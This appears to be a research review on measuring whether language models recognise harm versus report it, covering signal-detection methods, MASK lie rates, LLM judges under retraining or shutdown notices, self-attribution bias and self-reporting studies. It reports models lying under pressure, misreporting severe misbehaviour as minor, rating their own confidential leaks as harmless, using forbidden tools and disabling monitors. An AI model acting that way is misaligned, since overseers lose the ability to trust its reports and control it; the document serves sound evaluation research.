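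The exact values of τ may be unreliable. The models responded to whether a tool would help or harm, but hardly at all to how much, so their answers changed abruptly at one point, whereas the fitted curve rises gradually. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers never reached 50%, so τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve. Dong and colleagues rely only on the sign of τ and the models' ranking by τ.

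To find out how much of this conservatism was a preference for the word "No", they asked 16 of the models the same questions in reverse, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?" A model that is reluctant to approve will tend to answer "Yes" to this, but a model biased towards the word "No" will answer "No" again. If τ_d is the true reluctance and b is the preference for "No", the ordinary wording measures τ_d + b and the reversed wording measures τ_d − b, so τ_d is half the sum of the two results and b is half their difference.

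Qwen3.5-27B had a criterion of +3.07 under the ordinary wording, which split into a preference for "No" of 3.24 and a reluctance of −0.17, so almost none of its apparent caution concerned the tools. Three other models showed the same pattern, while the remaining twelve stayed conservative after the correction. Gemma-2-27b, for instance, had a criterion of +2.50, which split into a reluctance of 2.80 and a slight preference for "Yes". The correction is uncertain because the models answered the reversed questions less consistently, and for some models the fit to those answers failed.

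An evaluator can do the same with the chlorine plans by asking "Is this outcome bad?" and, separately, "Is this outcome acceptable?" Suppose the criterion for condemning a plan is 1.0 with the first wording and −0.8 with the second. The true reluctance is then 0.1 and the preference for "No" is 0.9. An evaluator who asked only the first question would have mistaken the preference for "No" for a bias in favor of water companies.

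A criterion measured on one topic may not apply to another. Across 18 models, sensitivity on FLIPACT predicted sensitivity on three of four other tests of when to act, with correlations of about 0.7. The criterion on FLIPACT was almost unrelated to the criterion on two of the tests and weakly related to it on a third, and the positive correlation on the fourth depended on three models. This fits the idea that willingness varies with topic and setting, although the models' criteria fell within a narrow range, which makes any relation harder to detect.

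### Changing one quantity without the other

If recognition and reluctance are distinct, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tested this with steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. They derived the pattern from the difference between the model's activity when it answered "Yes" and when it answered "No". On a separate test of whether to call a software tool, steering Mistral Small raised its call rate from 37% to 55% and moved its criterion from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by about three points because many of the extra calls were ones the model shouldn't have made.

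Steering made 11 of 16 models significantly readier to act, but only four of them also passed the researchers' further checks, which included a comparison with random patterns of the same strength. The researchers also chose only from steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, which partly explains why d′ stayed steady.

They then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, which made the shift permanent. Qwen3-8B's criterion on FLIPACT went from +2.33 to −2.11, and its accuracy rose from 60% to 64%. Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any of the four, although the researchers could rule out a meaningful change in only two. But when they reversed the questions, most of the shift reversed too. The models had mostly learned to answer "Yes", even when asked whether using the tool was a mistake. Some broader readiness to act still carried over to tests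 that have no "Yes" answer.

Training the models on the correct answers instead raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but it both improved sensitivity and shifted the criterion. So when a model improves after this kind of training, an evaluator can't tell from the improvement alone whether the model had been unable to recognize the correct answer or unwilling to report it.

Developers more often change a model's behaviour with a system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. These covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each priority came in three versions (vague, explicit, and explicit with a default for doubtful cases), and each version had three wordings. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted refusing an unsafe request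 as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

Whether the prompt favoured answering or refusing had a larger effect on the criterion (c) than on sensitivity (d′). It accounted for 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for d′. The average c was 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models had a lower c with the latter. At a typical d′ of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More explicit prompts also made models readier to refuse, with no reliable change in d′.

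The contrast is real but smaller than those percentages suggest. Average d′ was 2.46 with prompts that favoured answering and 2.25 with prompts that asked for evidence. That gap of 0.21 is close to the 0.25 shift in c. The percentages differ partly because d′ is the noisier estimate. A shift in c also affects behaviour more than an equal shift in d′, because it changes z(H) and z(F) by its full size, while a shift in d′ changes each by half.

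The study has little data on the strongest models. Ten open models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, prompts still affected the criterion more, but only eight of those requests were unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro's d′ of 4.08, the highest in the study, may be due more to those few requests than to the model. The researchers also warn that sensitivity in refusing doesn't directly measure whether a model recognises harm.

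Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, predicted that changing a model's temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, would move the criterion without changing sensitivity. The study tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. The study used the probability a model gave to its own answer as the evidence, and measured sensitivity by how well this probability separated correct answers from wrong ones.

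Temperature affects both measures. When the base version of Llama 3 answered one set of questions, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased its c from −2.51 to −1.43 and its AUC from 0.75 to 0.86, while its accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. The higher temperature changed the model's answers and spread out their probabilities, which made the correct ones easier to pick out without making the model more knowledgeable. An evaluator who compared two models at different temperatures could mistake this effect for a difference in recognition.

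The automatic scoring also marked some correct answers as wrong, missing 30% of matches in a sample that a person checked. Cacioli argues that this affects all temperatures equally because the same questions produce the same wordy answers. This argument is hard to accept in full because the study's main finding depends on temperature changing the answers.

In the study, the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 had nearly the same sensitivity, differing by 0.06, but their criteria differed by 0.48. Post-training seems here to have changed when the model commits to an answer more than what it can distinguish. But a prompt telling the instruction-trained models to be conservative barely moved their criterion and lowered their sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Instructions can evidently impair a model's judgement as well as discourage the model from stating it, at least in models this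 small.

### When one kind of outcome varies more than the other

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves have the same width. This may well be false, because bad outcomes could range from obvious poisonings to subtle accounting frauds, while the harmless ones all look much alike.

To check whether the evidence varies equally across good and bad outcomes, an evaluator needs several points on the ROC curve. These can come from asking the model for a rating from 1 to 6 and treating each rating in turn as the threshold, or from the model's answer probabilities. Plotting z(H) against z(F) should give a straight line. Its slope, s, is the spread of the evidence across good outcomes divided by the spread across bad ones, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, as low as about 0.5 for the models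 trained to follow instructions. In those tests correct answers took the place of bad outcomes, so a slope below 1 means the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

Slopes like that could overturn the comparison between models A and B. If s were 0.46, a single line would pass through both of their results, and A and B could be the same model at two different thresholds. A's expected score in a forced choice would then be about 80% instead of 93%. The evaluator should therefore run the forced choice rather than rely on the prediction. The measured result may still differ from the prediction. In Cacioli's study, forced choices among four answers gave much higher sensitivity than the answer probabilities did, partly because two of the models got nearly every question right.

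With several points in hand, an evaluator can replace d′ with a version that allows for unequal widths:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

When s is 1, this reduces to the ordinary formula. (Cacioli's paper prints it with s multiplying z(H), which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio.) The AUC is safer than either formula because an evaluator can measure it directly from the points without assuming bell curves. In one test by Dong and colleagues, retraining Qwen3-8B to be more willing to act appeared to raise its d′ by 0.72, but the AUC fell slightly. The slope was 1.42, and the apparent gain came from moving along a curve that the equal-width formula fits poorly.

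### Answers that are neither "bad" nor "fine"

Models often decline to give a judgement, and the evaluator has to decide how to count those responses. Suppose a model reads 100 dangerous water plans, calls 30 bad and 10 fine, and declines to comment on 60. It then reads 100 harmless plans, calls 2 bad and 93 fine, and declines to comment on 5.

| How the evaluator counts "I can't comment" | H | F | d′ | c |
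|---|---|---|---|---|
| As "fine" | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| As "bad" | 90% | 7% | 2.76 | 0.10 |
| Leaves it out | 75% | 2% | 2.71 | 0.68 |

The same 200 answers can make the model look very reluctant or hardly reluctant at all, depending on how refusals are counted. Counting them as "fine" best shows what a user would learn from the model, because a user who gets no warning may go ahead. But it understates recognition, since the model declined twelve times as often on the dangerous plans and so must have distinguished them somehow. Leaving refusals out is the hardest choice to defend here, because it discards most of the dangerous plans and almost none of the harmless ones.

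A better approach is to treat refusal as a middle answer between "fine" and "bad". This gives two points on the ROC curve, one for "bad" alone and one for "bad" or a refusal, and joining them with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.92. This approach works only if the model refuses more often as the evidence of harm grows. If it refused equally often on dangerous and harmless water plans, the refusals would reflect a rule about the topic and carry no information about the outcomes.

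Gupta and Tanwisuth counted requests for clarification and offers of safer help as failures to refuse. A model that stops refusing a dangerous request and asks what the user intends will therefore look less sensitive to harm, or less willing to refuse, even if it has become neither. This could affect the results, because prompts that favoured clarification raised the share of clarifying answers from 32% to 47% across the whole study. The labels were also uncertain, since a small language model assigned them and a person who checked 105 answers from the three strongest models agreed with 69% of the labels. A lenient judge can also lower the measured criterion by accepting "minor concern" as "bad".

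The options an evaluator offers a model also affect its criterion. Dong and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, on decisions about whether to call a software tool. When JEV judged only whether calling the tool was right, its criterion was −1.15, meaning it was very ready to act. When it could also ask a question or decline, its criterion moved to +0.02. Evaluators who want to know how a model will behave in use should offer it the options it will have there, and test the forced choice separately.

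## Measuring how pressure, stakes and self-interest change the report

Asking a model about the chlorine plan twice can sometimes show whether it missed the danger or kept quiet about it. In the neutral condition, the prompt gives the model no reason to misreport. In the pressure condition, the prompt adds one, such as a note that the utility will drop the consultancy using the model if its plan gets a bad review. If the model calls dangerous plans bad and harmless ones fine in the neutral condition, but calls the dangerous ones fine under pressure, it can recognise the danger and the note has changed its report.

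### Comparing answers item by item

Suppose a model reads the same 200 dangerous plans in a neutral condition and under pressure. It calls 180 of them bad in the neutral condition but only 150 under pressure. Between the two conditions, 34 answers change from "bad" to "fine" and 4 change from "fine" to "bad". The rate therefore falls by (34 − 4)/200, or 15 points, with a standard error of √(34 + 4 − 30²/200)/200, or 2.9 points. If each condition had used a different set of plans, the standard error would have been 3.7 points, because differences in difficulty between plans would have added noise.

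Answers also vary between identical runs, so the evaluator should run the neutral condition twice. If 8 answers change between the two neutral runs, about 8 of the changes under pressure are probably noise. The evaluator should also run the harmless twins under both conditions, to see whether pressure makes the model less likely to condemn all plans or only the dangerous ones.

All of this assumes that the added text is not evidence about the plan. Suppose the note says instead that the county health inspector has approved it. Inspectors approve safe plans more often than dangerous ones, so the approval is some evidence that the plan is safe, and a model that moves from "bad" to "fine" may have changed its assessment and reported the new one faithfully. A note E carries no evidence when P(E | dangerous) = P(E | safe), because it then doesn't change the odds that the plan is dangerous. The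 threat to drop the consultancy nearly meets this condition. If anything, a utility is more likely to threaten its reviewers when its plan is dangerous, so the threat can't justify a more favorable verdict.

To check whether the note also acts as evidence about the plan's safety, the evaluator can tell the model that a consultant, rather than the model, received the note, and ask whether the plan was in fact safe. If the model still calls the plan dangerous, the note probably hasn't changed its view of the water.

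The added text also should not change the task. If the system prompt tells the model to write a press release, the model is no longer being asked whether the plan is safe, and a cheerful press release reveals little about its judgement. Any extra paragraph might also distract a model, so the neutral prompt should contain one of the same length on a dull subject, such as the consultancy's office hours.

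### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

The best-known test of this kind is the one that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues presented in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). It has 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition with a checkable answer, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test then runs as follows:

1. The evaluator asks about the proposition directly, with no pressure, and repeats the question so that there are three answers.
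2. If it is a yes-or-no matter, the evaluator adds two indirect questions whose answers ought to fit the direct one. Answers that all agree count as the model's belief. If they conflict, the model has no belief for the purposes of the test.
3. The evaluator sends the pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false. It may ask the model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, or supply the true figure privately while encouraging a different story for the customer.
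4. Another language model reads each answer and records which version of the proposition it commits to, if any. "Some people say" counts as no commitment.
5. A program compares the records. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the model lied. If the belief differs from the truth, the model was inaccurate.

The honesty score mostly doesn't need an answer key, because it only compares the model's own answers with each other. The accuracy score relies on a key made up of answers that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on. This is the weak kind of key, although the researchers also reviewed nearly every example by hand.

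Ren and colleagues followed the rule about evidence strictly, leaving out prompts claiming that "new evidence suggests" something, since these might change a model's belief or make it less certain. They also left out contested opinions, so MASK can test whether a model will deny that bacteria survive in untreated water, but not whether it will deny that making people ill is wrong. MASK counts only false statements as lies, so a model that says nothing about the cattle farm doesn't count as lying.

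Here are five of the models in the study. "Neither" covers evasive answers and cases where the model had no belief.

| Model | Lied | Stated its belief | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

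Under pressure, every model stated its belief in fewer than half of the scenarios, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet coming closest to half. GPT-4o's answers to neutral questions were right 79% of the time, but under pressure it contradicted its own belief in 45% of scenarios. A test with only neutral questions would not have detected these contradictions.

The official honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can score well without stating its belief. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, has the best score in the study, 86.9%, but stated its belief less often than any other model. It mostly dodged the question or had no stable belief to contradict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B also have similar official scores, though one stated its belief more than twice as often as the other. Evaluators should therefore always ask how often a model lied, how often it stated its belief, and how often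 it did neither.

The same problem affects the study's best-known finding. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) and honesty fell (−0.60). Part of the fall comes from small models having fewer beliefs. When Ren and colleagues removed the cases where a model had no belief, the correlation weakened, and it disappeared on a stricter measure that ran each prompt ten times. In a forum post also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the benchmark's creators say they are confident that models don't become more honest with scale, but not that they become less honest, which seems a fair reading.

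Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of single runs and at least once in ten runs in 42.1% of scenarios. If the chance of a lie on each run had been 26.6% in every scenario, that second figure would have been about 95%. So the model lied repeatedly in some scenarios and almost never in others, and its average lie rate is a poor predictor of what it will do in any particular scenario.

To check the method, the researchers later asked GPT-4o about its pressured answers in a way meant to take it out of its role. Excluding evasions, its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is reassuring mainly as evidence that GPT-4o's neutral answers are stable, because a question asked without pressure is much like the neutral question the labels came from.

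### Newer scores

Some models released later in 2025 do far better. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the leaderboard for the private scenarios, gives Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning an honesty score of 95.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.1% with reasoning and 72.3% without it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 49.1%. The top score is 96.3%, slightly above the top score of 96.1% in an earlier version from September 2025, Scale AI's *MASK*.

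These scores still count evasion and lack of belief in a model's favour. Scale Labs puts their share at roughly 25–35% of answers, so a model that scores 96% may not have stated its belief nearly every time. The scenario writers also developed their prompts against particular models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and the filtering favoured prompts that had drawn out a falsehood. This put older models at a disadvantage, and some of the apparent progress may only be because the prompts fit newer models less well.

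An independent project reran the benchmark with seven newer models. According to its preview, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, most lie about as often as their training compute would predict, or more often. Two are clearly more honest than their compute would predict and are also at or near the top for accuracy. The preview doesn't include the numbers or the models' names, so it is only weak support for the idea that the field has split. Still, the two exceptions make it hard to believe that more capable models have to lie more.

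MASK's scoring rules matter more because developers also use it to decide on releases. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recounts that xAI required its models to lie in fewer than half of cases, then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this raised no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. Half is a strange threshold anyway, because a model that judges treatment plans could meet it while contradicting its own belief 49% of the time under pressure, which would make it of little use.

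### When the neutral answer is itself trained

MASK treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief. But a model trained never to fault a water utility will call the chlorine plan safe with or without pressure. Because the two answers match, MASK counts the model as honest but mistaken, even if it recognised the danger both times. Making this training more effective therefore raises the model's honesty score.

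The indirect questions help only a little. If the training was patchy, the model might call the plan safe but admit, in answer to another question, that *Campylobacter* survives in untreated water. MASK would then record that the model has no belief, which also counts as not lying. That conflict is the most interesting result in the test for an evaluator looking for avoided conclusions, but it is counted only under "neither". Anyone adapting the method should read such items individually.

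A large shift under pressure is therefore informative, while no shift could mean that the model is honest, doesn't know the answer, or was trained to give the same answer regardless of pressure. Adding a permitted topic helps distinguish these explanations. If the model condemns the dairy plans in the neutral condition but approves them under pressure, the pressure can change its reports. If it approves the water plans in both conditions, despite knowing the relevant microbiology, which is the same for both topics, the evaluator has reason to suspect that it is already avoiding the conclusion about water in the neutral condition, but needs other methods to prove it.

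A shift under pressure also doesn't show that the neutral answer reflects the model's judgement. A model trained to be cautious may warn about every plan, then stop warning under pressure. Without the matched harmless plans, it would look like a model that judges outcomes well but stops reporting its judgement under pressure.

There is also a dispute about whether role-play counts as lying. Many MASK prompts cast the model as somebody with an interest in the falsehood, and an actor who says false things on stage deceives nobody. Ren and colleagues tried to address this objection by choosing realistic settings, such as press statements, where the output could plausibly mislead a real audience. The replication still lists separating deception from obedience and role-play as future work. The dispute hardly matters for the narrower question of what an evaluator can rely on. If the water company's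 system prompt is enough to make a model call a dangerous plan safe, nobody should rely on the model's assessment of the plan while that prompt is in place, whether or not the behaviour counts as lying.

### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges soften their verdicts when the prompt mentions consequences. They collected 1,520 answers to prompts from three published test sets and fixed them before judging began. Some answers were safe and helpful, some were refusals, some were openly harmful, and the rest were borderline, such as an explanation, without any safety warnings, of which household chemicals react dangerously.

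Three judge models labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for 18,240 judgements. The neutral prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added a notice that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

The largest shift came from DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. On borderline answers from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it called 33.1% unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the notice about millions of users. The retraining threat lowered the rate to 26.0%, and the shutdown threat, supposedly the most serious, lowered it only to 30.8%.

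The published rates can be used to check whether the judges became more reluctant to say "unsafe" or worse at telling harmful answers from safe ones. This check treats the borderline answers as bad outcomes and the safe, helpful ones as good outcomes. The values of d′ and c below were calculated for this report, not by the researchers.

| Judge and system prompt (HarmBench) | Borderline answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | d′ | c |
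|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, neutral | 38.7% | 10.0% | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, retraining threat | 32.7% | 7.3% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, neutral | 33.1% | 9.4% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, deployment notice | 23.3% | 8.1% | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3, neutral | 38.7% | 14.0% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3, deployment notice | 31.3% | 15.4% | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Qwen2.5-72B's results most clearly fit a change in reporting alone. Under the retraining threat, its d′ stays near 1.0 while its c rises from 0.78 to 0.95. But this result depends on few verdicts, since the model flagged only nine fewer of the 150 borderline answers and four fewer of the 150 safe ones.

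Under the deployment notice, c rises for both DeepSeek judges, but d′ also falls, so the study's largest shift may involve poorer discrimination as well as reluctance. With 150 answers of each kind, chance could produce falls in d′ of this size, so they are only weak evidence of poorer discrimination.

Leniency is also less general than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They compared three judges, three notices and four kinds of answer on two of the test sets, and they count 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient, including those with no change. In a recount from their full results, the judge became more lenient in 46 comparisons, stricter in 16 and stayed the same in 10. On HarmBench, 30 comparisons were more lenient and 3 were stricter. On WildGuard, which uses prompts from real users, the split was nearly even, at 16 to 13. The effect seems real on HarmBench, but why it mostly disappears on WildGuard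 is an open question.

The cause of the effect is less clear. The neutral prompt had no filler paragraph, so the judges may have reacted to any notice headed "important context" rather than to the stakes it described. This would fit with the finding that a threat and a reward pushed verdicts in the same direction. The researchers had expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, and they suggest that training has left these models with a general habit of avoiding conflict. Both explanations fit the data. Testing a notice unrelated to the stakes, such as one about office hours, would have helped to distinguish between them.

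"Models that receive consistently low scores" could also mean either the model that wrote the answer or the judge itself, so we can't tell leniency towards another model from self-protection. Even an honest judge might have a reason to raise its threshold for flagging an answer under the threats, because a false alarm would do more harm. That reason doesn't apply to the deployment notice, where the sensible threshold is lower because a missed harm could reach millions of people.

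DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning, and Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these texts for any mention of the consequences. They found none and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But they searched by keyword, so they would have missed a remark such as "a lot rides on this". It is also puzzling that they found no matches at all, because the keywords included "consequence", "permanently" and "production", which a judge discussing poisons and drugs ought to use fairly often for reasons unrelated to its prompt. Until somebody reads a sample of the texts, the result is a better reason to check the search than to conclude that the bias leaves no trace.

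### Judging one's own work

A model that drafted the chlorine plan may rate it more favorably than a model that was only given the plan. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing where the same piece of work appears in a conversation. In the baseline, the model rates work that appears in the user's message. In the other versions, the work appears as the model's own output, either earlier in the same reply or in its previous reply.

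One experiment used patches that GPT-5 wrote for real software problems. Automatic tests show whether a patch works, so the ratings can be checked reliably. In the baseline, GPT-5 rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time (an AUC of 0.99). The AUC was 0.92 when it rated a patch from its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

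So the ratings carried less information about which patches worked, which a lower threshold for approval alone wouldn't explain. An evaluator who had seen only those ratings would have concluded that GPT-5 was worse at spotting broken code than it is, since the baseline shows that it can recognise the faults. The study can't show whether GPT-5 still recognised the faults in its own patches but rated them generously anyway, or whether it checked them less carefully.

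Other tests gave more alarming results. In one, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch containing a planted security flaw when the patch was its own. In another, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of a leak after it had emailed confidential documents in a simulated company. It sometimes rated the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 when reading about it afresh, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

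Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model outright that it had written a patch moved the average rating by no more than about half a point out of ten. The position of the work in the conversation had a much larger effect. If the bias came from a strong model reasonably expecting its own code to be good, telling the model that it had written the patch should have raised the rating too. For coding tasks, the bias also largely disappeared when the researchers placed another model's patch in the rating model's own earlier turn. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer made no consistent difference.

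This bias doesn't require a wish to escape blame. The researchers compare it to the way people defend a choice because they made it, and they note that the models showed a result one might expect from scheming but no sign of scheming itself. The conversations were short and simple, so the size of the bias in long working sessions is unknown. An evaluator can easily avoid the bias by opening a new conversation and pasting the work into the user's message. Detecting it is harder, because a test in which a model judges other people's work may not show it.

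### Answering when asked and volunteering

Everything so far has involved asking the model for a verdict, but in ordinary use, users might not ask for one. A model that admits a fault when asked may never mention it unprompted. Admitting faults and volunteering them are separate dispositions that need separate tests.

In October 2026, Golchin and Wetter published *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, a study of whether models report their own misbehaviour unprompted. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6 on 150 tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour. Some were maths or science problems with a hint that might sway the answer. In others, the hint looked like a leaked answer. The rest asked for a recommendation, such as financial advice, that the model might tailor to the user's age or another personal attribute. Each model had tools for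 reporting itself to an AI or human monitor. GPT-5 then read each session and decided whether there was anything to report.

The models were told to report any misbehaviour they noticed, but also that using the tools was optional and carried no reward or penalty. They made about 16% as many reports as there were cases to report. Requiring them to use a tool raised this ratio to 87%, and tying their evaluation to tool use raised it to 147%. The ratio can exceed 100% because it also counts reports of behaviour GPT-5 had found acceptable, so the share of real cases reported when tool use was optional may be lower than 16%.

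Golchin and Wetter's more detailed results suggest that models did report serious misbehaviour but described it as minor, which differs slightly from their statement that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. Of the 478 reported cases that GPT-5 rated medium or high in severity, the models labelled 474 as low.

The researchers attribute the low rate of reporting to unwillingness, because these models use tools very well. But a model can't report that a hint swayed its answer unless it notices that it did, and GPT-5 had the advantage of knowing which hint to look for. When they did file a report, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 named the type of misbehaviour correctly at least 95% of the time for sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a shortcut to the expected answer). For bias, accuracy ranged from about 50% to 78%, so some of the failures to report bias may well be failures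 to recognise it. The obvious check would have been to ask the models that filed no report whether the hint had influenced them, but the study didn't do this.

The models could also choose their monitor, and most preferred the AI to the human. When Golchin and Wetter offered junior, senior and lead human monitors, the reports went mainly to the AI or the junior, and almost none went to the lead. The researchers see this as a preference for leniency. They dismiss the models' explanation, that an AI monitor saves people's time, because the tool descriptions never mention time. But in offices, small matters go to junior staff. Sending the reports to the junior was therefore appropriate if the models really judged their misbehaviour to be minor. If they didn't, the false severity label is a more serious fault than the choice of monitor.

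In a version that rewarded tool use but blocked the first two attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro disabled a monitor in 47% of runs with two monitors available, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%. Disabling a monitor counted as using a tool, so a model could earn the reward that way without confessing to anything. All the models had this option, so it doesn't by itself explain the large difference between them.

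An evaluator can measure both whether a model volunteers a problem and whether it reports the problem when asked, by waiting until the model finishes its task before asking. The evaluator should ask both in the same conversation and in a new one where the user's message contains the finished work, because a model may judge work more leniently when it appears as its own. A model that says nothing during the task but answers correctly afterwards will only help users who know what to ask.

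Even a correct answer to a later question doesn't prove that the model had withheld its judgement. Suppose the utility asks a model only to fix the spelling in the chlorine plan. The model returns a corrected copy without mentioning the cattle farm. When the evaluator then asks whether the plan is safe, the model replies at once that people will fall ill. It may have recognised the danger while correcting the spelling, or it may have connected the farm with the chlorine only when asked about safety.

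## Questioning a model trained to stay neutral

A model may also decline to judge the chlorine plan and instead list the savings, mention the run-off, and leave the decision to the utility. The evaluator can accept that answer or rephrase the question to make declining harder.

| What the evaluator does | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the model abstain | It shows what a user would get | A model with no judgement looks like one that withholds it |
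| Forces "bad" or "fine" | Every outcome gets a verdict | The model may pick a side only because it has to |
| Offers a middle answer | Some outcomes really are mixed | "Neutral" can mean balanced, unsure or unwilling |
| Asks for a probability or a rating | The model can give a graded answer without condemning anything | All the numbers may bunch at one end |
| Asks for a ranking of several outcomes | The model can put them in order without calling any of them bad | The ranking doesn't show where "bad" begins |
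| Asks which of two outcomes is worse | The model can answer without calling either one bad | A habit of picking the first option can look like a judgement |

Middle answers are the hardest to interpret. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) cite research on human respondents in which a middle category added ambiguity. They argue that offering "maybe" differs from offering a way not to answer. An evaluator can split the middle option into "about as much good as harm", "the plan leaves out something I need" and "I would rather not judge". For the chlorine plan, "about as much good as harm" is wrong, but asking for more information may be reasonable.

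Ratings can show that a model distinguishes two outcomes even when its answers criticize neither. If it puts the chance of illness at 8% for a dangerous plan and 1% for a matched harmless plan, and the ratings differ in a similar way across a hundred such pairs, the model can tell dangerous plans from harmless ones, even though a rating of 8% would not warn a reader of the danger.

There is some evidence that models that deny a behaviour when asked about it directly can still give informative answers when asked to compare two situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine sets of tests and asked each model to predict its own results. One set tested whether models would use forbidden tools. When asked how often they would do this, the models nearly always said never, and their answers did not correlate with their behaviour. When asked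 which of two situations was more likely to make them do it, their choices correlated with their behaviour at 0.21. This correlation is weak, and the researchers note that comparisons may simply be easier to make.

### Models that won't take a side

Much of the evidence on neutrality comes from politics, where developers have a reason to train models not to take sides. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Twelve earlier studies had given the quiz to language models, and ten told the models to pick an answer.

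Röttger and colleagues gave the quiz to ten models, all now long out of date, without that instruction. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for only 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the answers that didn't pick an option. Of these, 95 contained an explicit disclaimer that the model couldn't express an opinion. Only six were outright refusals, while 63 argued both sides and 22 argued one. At least 17 answers must therefore have contained the disclaimer while arguing for one side.

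Telling the models that they had to choose worked well on GPT-3.5 and Mistral but hardly at all on GPT-4. Adding that the user would otherwise lose their job made the Llama 2 models stop answering.

The researchers also compared GPT-3.5's and Mistral's quiz answers with free text the models wrote, such as blog posts. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the quiz but mostly disagreed in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. The free-text prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so both formats forced an answer, and the comparison doesn't show what the models would have written without being forced to take one.

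Wachter and colleagues let models decline to take a position. They gave each model the same 105 political statements 105 times and used another language model to label the answers. ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a position 92.6% of the time, and Llama 3.2 1B did so 55.0%. The researchers then estimated each model's leaning using only its remaining answers. Both models fell between versions the researchers had trained to be liberal and versions they had trained to be conservative. The researchers conclude that such models avoid politics more than they lean to one side. Separating avoidance from leaning is sensible, but the estimate of ChatGPT's leaning is based on about eight answers in each run of 105 statements, and those may well concern the least sensitive statements.

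In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) offered models "Neutral" and "Refused" as separate answers to questions on 20 topics. On abortion, GPT-4 Turbo refused about 91% of the time, but its other answers were all at the pro-choice extreme. Its score again depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 1 (as opinionated as possible), it scores 0.09 if refusals count as neutral and 1.00 if they are left out.

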